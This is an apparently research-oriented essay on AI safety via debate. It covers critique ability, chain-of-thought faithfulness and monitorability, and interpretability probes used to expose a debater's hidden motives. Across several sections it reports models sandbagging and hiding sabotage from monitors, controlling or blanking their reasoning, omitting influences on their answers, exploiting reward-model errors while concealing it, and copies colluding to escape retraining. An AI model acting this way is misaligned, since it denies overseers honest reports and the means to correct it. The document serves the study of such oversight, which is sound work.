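A debater may judge an argument correctly and still fail to tell the judge why. It may be unable to put its reasons into words, it may give reasons that played no part in its answer, or it may know its real reasons and withhold them. An opponent is most useful when a debater withholds a fact that both of them know, because the opponent can win by mentioning it. The opponent helps less when the debater can't express its reasons, since another copy of the same model will usually have the same trouble. If a stated reason isn't the real one, the opponent may never find out.

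### Recognizing a flaw and describing it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried to measure the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws in an answer and its ability to explain them. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe a flaw in it. In one example, a summary sets a story about a quiet king in a medieval kingdom, when the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. The critique was that the summary should mention the game. The same model learned all three tasks, so the researchers expected it to be able to use the same knowledge for each.

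The three abilities were compared on one scale by measuring how good the model's summaries were when it wrote one, and how much they improved when it wrote two and the better one was picked in one of two ways. In one condition, the model chose the summary it thought less likely to have a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were.

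Suppose half of the model's summaries are good. A quarter of the pairs then contain two good summaries and a quarter contain two bad ones, so the choice only matters for the remaining half. If the model recognizes the bad summary in 60% of these mixed pairs and guesses in the rest, it picks the good one 80% of the time. Over all pairs, 65% of the chosen summaries are good, compared with 50% without a choice. If it can describe the flaw in only 40% of the mixed pairs, and the choice is random in the rest, 60% of the chosen summaries are good. The two results differ by only five points, even though the model can't explain a third of the flaws it recognizes.

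On real summaries and a logic puzzle, the models were better at recognizing flaws than describing them, and the gap showed no clear trend as the models got larger. But on six-digit addition and a reading test, critiques worked better than the model's own assessment of whether an answer was wrong. This is possible because the model had to criticize every answer, even one it rated perfect, and a lucky guess counted if it was right, so whoever checked the critiques supplied some of the knowledge.

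The gap may also include cases where the model had no reason it could describe. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognize the style of a writer who often makes mistakes and rate the summary as poor without detecting any particular mistake. The human ratings were also imperfect, since people found about 50% more flaws when they could read the model's critiques.

More recent work suggests that the gap depends partly on what training rewards. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and at first rewarded it only for matching human experts' scores. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case, a verifier that gave it 0.5 for an invented algebra mistake would earn the full reward. The researchers therefore trained another model to rate whether the stated flaws were real and justified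 the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The verifier had apparently become better at describing flaws but not at recognizing bad proofs. However, the ratings came from the same model used to train the verifier, so some of the gain may be judge hacking.

Google DeepMind's debate training supports the same conclusion, since Bob learned to classify solutions much more easily than to convince the judge. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains the two skills in separate stages. In one of its examples, the model could detect an error after the first stage but didn't suggest a correction that led to the right answer until after the second.

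Other studies have tested whether a model can locate an error. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, inserted errors that undermined the main claims of scientific papers. GPT-5, the best model they tested, found the error within ten guesses 39.1% of the time. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) compared systems that detect false statements in medical text. One ranked second of five at detection but located the false part no more often than chance, partly because it broke the text into simple facts and often failed to extract the false one.

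A model can also cite the faulty sentence in a text without being able to tell that text from a correct version. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Most of the models tended to report an error in both. In one dataset, the models had cited the faulty sentence in about 70% of these failures. A judge who saw only the faulty note would think the model had understood the error. Similarly, if Bob objects to everything, he will sometimes quote the line that is wrong.

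Competition gives Bob a reason to practice describing flaws, but it also rewards him for inventing them if the judge can't tell the difference. When he recognizes a flaw that he can't describe, Alice has no reason to help him.

### Turning experience into a guide

Some knowledge is hard to explain because it comes from a very large number of examples. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes imagines two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by looking at energy or at forces. Each says that their approach has usually worked better, but neither has a logical argument for it. To find out who is right, someone would have to go back through the problems the debaters learned from, and Barnes thinks it would be impractical to do this every time such a dispute came up.

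Imitative generalization is a proposal to go through the examples once and produce a guide that people can read and assess. In Barnes's example, every husky in the labeled photos is standing in snow, but the new photos include huskies on grass. A standard image classifier might learn that snow means husky. Under imitative generalization, people who know nothing about dog breeds would label the originally labeled photos themselves, using a candidate guidebook. A guidebook scores well if it leads them to the right labels and they find it plausible. They then use the highest-scoring guidebook to label the new photos, and a model learns to imitate their labels.

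A guide's score is its initial plausibility multiplied by the probability it leads people to give each photo's correct label. Suppose people find "a husky is a fluffy dog like a wolf" 100 times as plausible as "a husky is a dog in snow". If both guides lead people to give every correct label a probability of 95%, the wolf guide scores 100 times higher. But snow is easy to spot, so the snow guide might raise that probability to 96%. This small advantage compounds with each photo, so the scores are equal after about 440 photos, and after 1,000 the snow guide's score is about 350 times higher. Human judgment can therefore rule out a strange guide only if a sensible one fits the examples nearly as well.

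The people labeling the photos have only the guide to work with, so if it leaves out what matters, their labels will be wrong. This makes the guide different from an explanation of an answer the model has already given, which can be just a plausible story about a decision the model made in another way.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable form for the guide. For realistic questions, a written guide might have to include physical constants, principles for understanding history and thousands of rules of thumb. It would then be too long for anyone to read, so people would rely on debaters to point out the implausible parts. It would also be hard to search all possible texts for a good one. A neural network is much easier to improve automatically, but people can't read it. Attaching written labels to its parts might help, though a part labeled "husky" could be detecting snow instead.

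Barnes said in 2021 that she didn't know of a version of this idea that seemed likely to work. The later *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. So far, the idea only describes what would fill this gap in debate.

### Hints that models don't mention

A model can also give clear reasons that don't explain its answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of one such test, run in 2025 by Chen and others at Anthropic. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

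Young ran a similar experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. If it switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged from the model's chain of thought whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Suppose a model first answers A, then gets a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If it now answers C and its chain of thought works through the chemistry without mentioning the professor, its reasoning counts as unfaithful.

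The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. The last two columns of the table show how often each of two scoring methods found an acknowledgment.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then a panel of models |
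|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gave this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules and least open about an expert's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. But the numbers depend heavily on the scoring method. The second method counted any text with a phrase such as "the professor believes" as acknowledging the hint, and used a panel of models only if it found no such phrase. In many of the expert cases, the model had probably mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as its own conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under the first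 method and first under the second. Young did not check either method against human labels, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also much higher than the 39% in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the criteria for acknowledgment differed.

Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. In another condition, Young only reordered the options, and the models still switched to the chosen wrong answer 186 times. If as many switches happened by chance with the hint about an earlier conversation, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases. The hint wouldn't have influenced the answer in those cases, so the model would have had no reason to mention it.

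*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to try C first, find an argument that seems to work and stop there. The model would not have looked for that argument without the hint, but the argument would still have produced the answer, so the model's account would be incomplete rather than false. This is a reasonable objection to treating every explanation that omits a hint as made up, but the experiments behind it used only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

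A more recent model also does not mention some influences on its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers. Astra's chain of thought, even when long, gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. However, its final answers cited the opinion more often than did those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

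In Young's experiment, a rough keyword search found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress in their answers what they know. The difference could also arise because answers to multiple-choice questions often give few reasons of any kind.

In a debate, Bob could refute answer C by finding the mistake in Alice's chemistry. He wouldn't need to know about the professor, and the judge would reach the right conclusion. But he couldn't show why Alice had chosen C just by arguing with her. A developer could find out by running a copy of Alice on the question without the sentence about the professor, and a debate could allow Bob to request this test. This would work well for a short question, but in a long document he might not know which sentence to remove.

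### What a monitor can learn

A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves out a lot. If a model writes that the tests check only two inputs and that it will return the expected values for those two, a reader knows it is cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. The monitor is usually another model, and a better monitor can learn more from the same text.

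In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with three types of evaluation, 13 in total. In some, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72, while one that flagged every run as cheating would score zero.

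In nearly every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also gave several leading models high scores in 2025, though its method does not test models that are trying to avoid detection.

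OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This resembles cross-examination, except that the model could still see its earlier reasoning. The questions improved monitorability, but less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. Cross-examination that relies on a debater's public replies may therefore miss much of what its private reasoning would show.

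OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, this was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost nothing. The difference narrowed when the researchers compared long chains of thought of similar length, but it remained in a few tests, including the one with patients' opinions.

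Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra had to match an official's nickname to a name but was instructed to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still gave the correct answer.

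When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes hid sabotage from them. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught far more of the sabotage than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed to write down to complete a task, so the danger that it evades monitors may be greatest on tasks it can do with little written reasoning.

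These results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But the system card reports some cases where Astra tried to evade monitoring just because it knew it was being monitored. These cases are more worrying for debate, because debaters would know from the rules that someone is looking for their mistakes.

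Changes in model architecture could reduce monitorability further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without expressing it in text. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models which reason in continuous internal states would limit what an overseer can see, even if their training never rewarded concealment.

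An opponent can still correct many omissions. If Alice recommends a supplier and leaves out a product recall, Bob can win by mentioning the recall, which the judge can look up. But if she recommended the supplier to please a manager and doesn't say so, Bob may suspect her motive but be unable to prove it. The best evidence might be in her private reasoning.

### Whether to show the opponent

Suppose Alice writes in her private chain of thought that she hasn't confirmed the supplier's delivery dates but her case looks stronger with them. If Bob could read this, he could quote it to the judge, who would see why it matters without knowing anything about suppliers. A remark in her chain of thought may also lead Bob to the one false claim in an argument of 1,024 claims, but only if Alice knows which claim is false.

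Alice loses points when Bob quotes the remark, so training will make such remarks less common. She might learn to confirm delivery dates, or just to stop writing that she hasn't. Both earn the same reward, and the second is probably easier to learn.

OpenAI argues that chains of thought are informative partly because training treats them as private and doesn't punish the model for what it writes there. It says a model may still learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to lead to low rewards. Showing Alice's chain of thought to Bob but not to the judge wouldn't remove this pressure, because her reward would still depend on how Bob used it.

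Bob could also quote Alice's reasoning unfairly. A chain of thought includes ideas that the model tries and abandons. In OpenAI's tests with impossible programming tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some honest runs by GPT-5.6 Sol because the reasoning included shortcuts that the model later reversed. An opponent rewarded for winning would have an incentive to quote the shortcut and leave out the reversal. Alice would need the right to quote the rest, and the judge would have to read much more.

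It may be better to keep private reasoning out of the debates used for training and let a separate auditor read a sample of it. The developer could then learn that Alice was adding unconfirmed dates, without rewarding or punishing the text that revealed it. But retraining her until the auditor found nothing suspicious would also favor reasoning that merely looked innocent. Showing the reasoning to Bob and the judge is less risky after training, when the verdicts no longer affect the model, but a model that knows they will see its reasoning might still write differently.

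### When the origin of an argument matters

Some arguments are good regardless of how they were produced. If Alice draws up a conference schedule only to please the organizer, and a complete check finds no conflicts, her motive doesn't make the schedule any worse. The same is true of a model's valid proof in Lean. Rejecting either because of how it was produced would discard a correct result for no benefit.

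Where an argument came from matters when the judge has to take part of it on trust. Suppose Alice says that the supplier is reliable, based on patterns in thousands of contracts that the judge can't examine. If she says this about 90% of reliable suppliers and 20% of unreliable ones, a judge who began at 50% should raise the probability to about 82%. But she might use the same words if the manager preferred this supplier and she would call it reliable whether or not it was. In that case her statement is no evidence, and the judge should stay at 50%.

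Bob can help if he can show the judge delivery records. If he has only his own impression of the same contracts, the judge is left with two opinions, and it matters a great deal whether they came from the contracts or from the manager's preference.

An argument can also mislead even when the judge has confirmed that every line is true. Alice might list the supplier's five real advantages and leave out the recall. Bob can point out the recall if he knows about it. If he doesn't, a judge who knows that Alice wanted to please the manager has a reason to look for omitted disadvantages, though her motive doesn't show that the supplier is a bad choice.

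## Using a debater's internal states as evidence

If Alice recommended the supplier to please a manager, Bob may have no document that proves it. But the motive can only have influenced her recommendation through her activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word at each of its layers. Reading those numbers might reveal what she left out of both her argument and her chain of thought. The results could go to Bob, the judge or the developer, and who receives them affects how easily a debater can misuse the readings or learn to evade them.

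### Debaters who inspect each other

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a debate between two copies of the same model, Alice and Bob, in which Bob can examine Alice's internals and use what he finds to win. Both have transparency tools, software for studying what happens inside a model. Cross-examination lets Bob inspect a saved copy of Alice from when she made a particular claim. If he finds signs of deception or dangerous plans, he presents them to the judge, who sees only the evidence he selects and his explanation of it.

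The rules of Hubinger's version also require the second debater to defend an answer it rates as less likely, so a judge who punished every sign of deception would punish it for following the rules. The judge would have to distinguish arguing an assigned case from deception that matters outside the debate. Hubinger suggests limiting each model's goals to the current debate, but he expects this to be hard to enforce.

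Training Bob to use the tools is another problem. He has to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that inspecting it helps him win. Learning to catch deception seems to require examples of deceptive models, which the developer is trying not to create. Researchers have since deliberately built some for tests, but if Bob practices on them, he may still not recognize deception that arises in another way.

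Debaters could also argue about a model's weights instead of about an answer. For example, they might debate whether a model has a hidden goal that would lead it to sabotage research, each using evidence from the weights. This could achieve more than existing interpretability tools, because a debater might invent a better tool in order to win. But a dishonest debater might also win with a false but persuasive interpretation, and most judges know less about weights than about more familiar subjects, such as suppliers.

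Both designs assume that Bob wants to expose Alice. The zero-sum reward gives him a reason to. But if both copies are deceptive and care more about avoiding retraining than about winning, each may ignore what it finds in the other. They may not need to communicate, since two copies of one model can reach the same decision separately. One reply is that inspection could still be useful while models are too weak to coordinate, perhaps for long enough to build systems that help with safety research. Skeptics doubt that an AI capable of breakthroughs in this research would still be that safe.

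A developer could test for collusion by telling some copies of Alice to make claims they know are false, then counting how many Bob reports. If he reports 90 out of 100, his silence in other debates is stronger evidence that Alice isn't lying. But he might report only the lies he recognizes as tests.

### What a probe could tell the judge

The developer could instead run the tools and give the results directly to the judge. One of the simplest tools is a linear probe, which turns an activation into a single score. To build one for insincerity, the developer collects some claims that Alice made sincerely and some that she knew were false, and records her activations at the same layer for each. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction, and a new claim's score depends on how far its activation lies in that direction.

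Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the average activation is (1, 3) for sincere claims and (3, 2) for insincere ones, subtracting the sincere average from the insincere one gives (2, −1). To score a claim, the probe doubles the first number in its activation and subtracts the second. The sincere average scores −1 and the insincere average scores 4, so the developer might set the threshold halfway between them, at 1.5. A new claim with the activation (4, 2) scores 6, so the probe flags it as insincere.

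This calculation is not specific to sincerity. If Alice made all the insincere claims because the developer told her to lie, the probe might detect that she is following that instruction and miss a lie she tells to please a manager.

Suppose that 10% of Alice's claims are insincere, and that a probe flags 80% of those and 5% of the sincere ones. These are the results for 1,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
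|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sincere | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A flagged claim then has a 64% chance of being insincere, and an unflagged one has a 2.3% chance. This is useful to a judge who initially put the chance at 10%, but more than a third of the flags are false alarms. If only 1% of the debater's claims were insincere, a flagged claim would have a 14% chance of being insincere.

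Sincere claims can also be false. If Alice is mistaken in one out of five sincere claims, 171 of the 855 sincere claims that the probe clears are false. She might also praise a supplier without believing what she says and happen to be right.

Bob could exploit the false alarms. If Alice makes 50 sincere claims and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that the probe flags at least one. He could show the judge that flag and leave out the other results. The judge should therefore see the results for every claim, or the developer should decide before the debate begins which claims to test.

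### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A probe may also detect something that the model doesn't use. Anthropic researchers studied this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) using a tool they developed, the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how a small change in the activation would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts, so it picks up words the model is generally ready to produce, even if it never produces them.

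For example, the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these replacements produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

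They then built ordinary probes for these unspoken concepts. Each probe was the average activation over several prompts that implied the same concept, minus the average for all the concepts. The researchers split each probe into a verbalizable part, which the lens could express in words, and a remainder. The verbalizable part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it for the verbalizable part of another concept's probe changed the answer to match the new concept on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer this way on 28% of prompts, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the verbalizable part fixed.

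Most of what these probes measured had little effect on the model's reasoning. A probe for insincerity could likewise respond to something that only accompanies insincerity. The experiment used concepts such as countries and animals, so it doesn't show how accurately a probe would detect a lie.

The pattern was even clearer when the researchers asked a model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The verbalizable part of a concept's representation made up only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing that part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a debater's reasoning, because the small part that a person can read strongly influences the model's answer.

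But the model also uses information that doesn't pass through the verbalizable part. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was.

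If the manager's preference affects Alice in the way line length affected this model, the lens may show nothing about it while she writes her recommendation. Bob could ask a saved copy of Alice whether the preference mattered, and the developer could read the copy's activations as it answered. The preference might then appear in the lens even if the copy denied that it mattered. But it might also appear only because Bob mentioned it. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction. If "manager" appeared after Bob's question, it would therefore be weak evidence that the preference had affected Alice's recommendation.

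### Translating activations into sentences

A list of words may not show the judge how the concepts relate to one another. "Supplier", "manager" and "approve" could mean that Alice wants to please the manager or that she has remembered who signs the contract. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to describe activations in sentences. Their method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

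1. The researchers take an activation from one point in a text.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

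Anthropic's account for general readers explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. Reconstructing the activation from the description is an indirect check, since a description that leaves out important information should produce a worse reconstruction. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both models on short texts from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. After this, the reconstructions accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

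The researchers used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. They sampled 50 points from each of the model's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if at least one description mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

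Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences could be due to chance. On six evaluations, pushing the model's activations toward the idea of a test raised the measured awareness, and pushing them away from it lowered it.

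These results support using the readings to compare situations, but not to estimate how likely it is that a given response involved awareness of a test. In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in its own writing. The method sampled only fifty points in a response several thousand words long, but even descriptions taken next to the model's written remarks about being tested showed no awareness. A judge should therefore be careful about treating a clean reading as a sign of honesty.

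### Readings that mislead

A reading can be partly right and still mislead the judge. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations at that point referred to deception.

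Bob could quote those descriptions as proof that Claude was lying. But the earlier descriptions showed no plan to deceive. The researchers concluded that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, then registered the mismatch as it answered. Another method, which estimates how internal features affect the output, supported this account. The model's answer was correct, but its instructions required it to report the tool's result accurately, and it did not. A judge who only wanted the sum could accept the answer, but an auditor would still want to know about the omission.

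The word "lie" in a reading might also refer to the other debater. When a model read search results that contained hidden instructions, the Jacobian lens showed that the model had recognized the attack. If Alice is honestly answering one of Bob's lies, her activations may likewise contain many concepts related to deception, and a simple search for those concepts would count against her.

Text descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring words. But the researchers tested these patterns on statements about the passage, which they could check against the passage. The patterns may not hold for statements about what the model believes.

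The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might guess what a model in Alice's position would be thinking without finding it in the activation. A direct question makes guessing easier. The researchers trained related systems to answer questions about activations, and rewording a question could shift the systems' scores by about 10%. One system confidently invented an explanation about how memorable a phrase was, when the actual subject was bypassing electronic locks. If Bob could choose the question, he could suggest the answer he wanted. It would be safer to have the verbalizer describe the activation without being asked a question, though the description might not mention the manager.

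Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of Alice, it might in principle hide things for her. For example, it could pass information to the reconstructor in a code that people can't read. The researchers found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. They also think a verbalizer may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't, because its reward depends on including whatever the activation contains. That is reasonable, but leaving out something that barely affects the reconstruction would lower the reward only slightly.

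The strongest evidence for these descriptions comes from an audit of a model with a planted flaw. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the models that score its answers, and to hide this. AI agents that could read the descriptions worked out the cause of the flaw without seeing the model's training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. The choice of layer still mattered, because descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring errors as a general phenomenon, while those from two-thirds of the way through didn't.

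### Testing a reading by changing the model

A reading of a debater's internal states is another claim that someone has to verify, and the judge usually can't verify it by looking at the numbers. If Bob supports the reading with an argument about neural networks, the judge again has to assess an argument they can't fully check, this time on a less familiar subject.

Bob could instead use the reading to predict what Alice will do when the developer changes her activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment like this on a rhyming couplet about a carrot, which Claude Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own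 activation. When the change was strong enough, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

A judge who knew nothing about activations could compare the prediction with the new couplet. In the supplier debate, Bob might predict that Alice will recommend a different company if the developer weakens her representation of the manager's approval. He would have to state this before the test, and software that neither debater controls would have to run it. The judge could then rely on the result while distrusting both debaters, as with the verified quotations in the reading experiments. Deleting the sentence about the manager's preference would be simpler, but it wouldn't help if the influence came from Alice's training.

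These tests are still unreliable. Changing the rhyme worked only about half the time, and some of the new couplets made little sense. In another case, the researchers asked for an odd number while telling the model that even numbers earned a reward. Claude usually gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, which made odd numbers much more common. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

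If Bob's prediction fails, the judge can't tell whether the reading was wrong or the change was too crude. If it succeeds, the judge learns something about why Alice chose the supplier, but not whether the supplier is reliable.

### Reading the belief behind an obfuscated argument

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so reading their internal states couldn't locate the flaw. It might still help the judge by revealing that the debater defending the conclusion doesn't believe it.

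Suppose Alice defends the false claim F by splitting it until she reaches 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. The table shows what we would find at each stage if we could read either debater's beliefs perfectly.

| Times Alice has split the argument | Number of claims | Belief that any one of them is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (F itself) | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 96.9% |
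| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

A probe that checked the 1,024 claims one by one would find almost no insincerity, because Alice believes each is very likely true. Her insincerity is detectable only near the top of the debate, so the judge should test what she believes about F, even though the debate leads down toward smaller claims.

This could make a large difference to the verdict. Suppose the judge thinks Alice is equally likely to be defending a true conclusion honestly or a false one with an obfuscated argument. Checking 100 of the 1,024 claims at random and finding no error lowers the chance that the conclusion is false from 50% to only about 47%. A probe for disbelief in F, as accurate as the hypothetical one above, would raise it to 94% if the probe raised a flag and lower it to 17% if it didn't.

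These numbers hold only if the probe detects what Alice believes and ignores which side she is arguing for. She argues throughout the debate that F is true, so her activations will contain plenty that is consistent with F being true. Her knowledge must also take a form that the probe can detect, and an expert's sense that an answer is wrong may work more like the automatic processing that the Jacobian lens missed.

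The probe's accuracy must also carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers can measure it only on questions with known answers, which may be easier or resemble the model's training data. Alice's private belief must also be correct. A judge who accepts it is trusting her expertise, much like Goldman's novice, and would not notice a mistake that both debaters share.

If all this held, the developer might not need the debate, because they could just ask a model about F and read its belief. Debate would still be useful for questions the model can answer only by working through an argument, since there would be no earlier belief to read. If the model's belief is correct but the model can't defend it, reading the belief could give the judge the answer when the debate can't, though the judge still wouldn't learn which step of the argument was wrong.

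### When the reading affects the reward

If the judge sees these readings during training, they will influence the verdicts, and training on those verdicts will change Alice. She might become more sincere, or her activations might change so that the probe no longer detects insincerity.

In the example with 1,000 claims, the probe flagged 125. If training made Alice completely sincere, the probe would still flag 5% of her claims by mistake, or 50. It would also flag 50 if she kept making 100 insincere claims but it flagged only 5% of those, the same rate as for sincere ones. The developer would see flags fall from 125 to 50 in both cases, but in the second they could no longer use a flag to tell whether a claim is sincere.

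Hubinger argues that it may be very hard to build tools that a deceptive model can't trick. He thinks developers probably need to build checks into training to prevent deception from developing, because looking for it afterwards may be too late. That makes it difficult to keep internal evidence out of training. A developer could train with one probe and keep another for a final check, but if both rely on the same features, training against the first may also make the second unreliable.

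Training can also change internal states in a useful way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that trained a model to explain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations eliminated most of the improvement. But this training rewarded the model for what it said about its principles, not for getting past a detector.

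As with private reasoning, keeping the readings for a separate audit would put less pressure on Alice, as long as the developer didn't keep retraining her until the readings looked good.

### Whether training explored the best arguments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Geoffrey Irving wrote with three colleagues in 2025, instead uses internal evidence to assess whether training taught the debaters to play as well as they can. This evidence would go to the developer, and the judge of a debate need not see it.

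A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent inside an AI company that does research in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The argument depends on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best play, debaters who play that well are mostly honest, further training keeps them honest during use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm.

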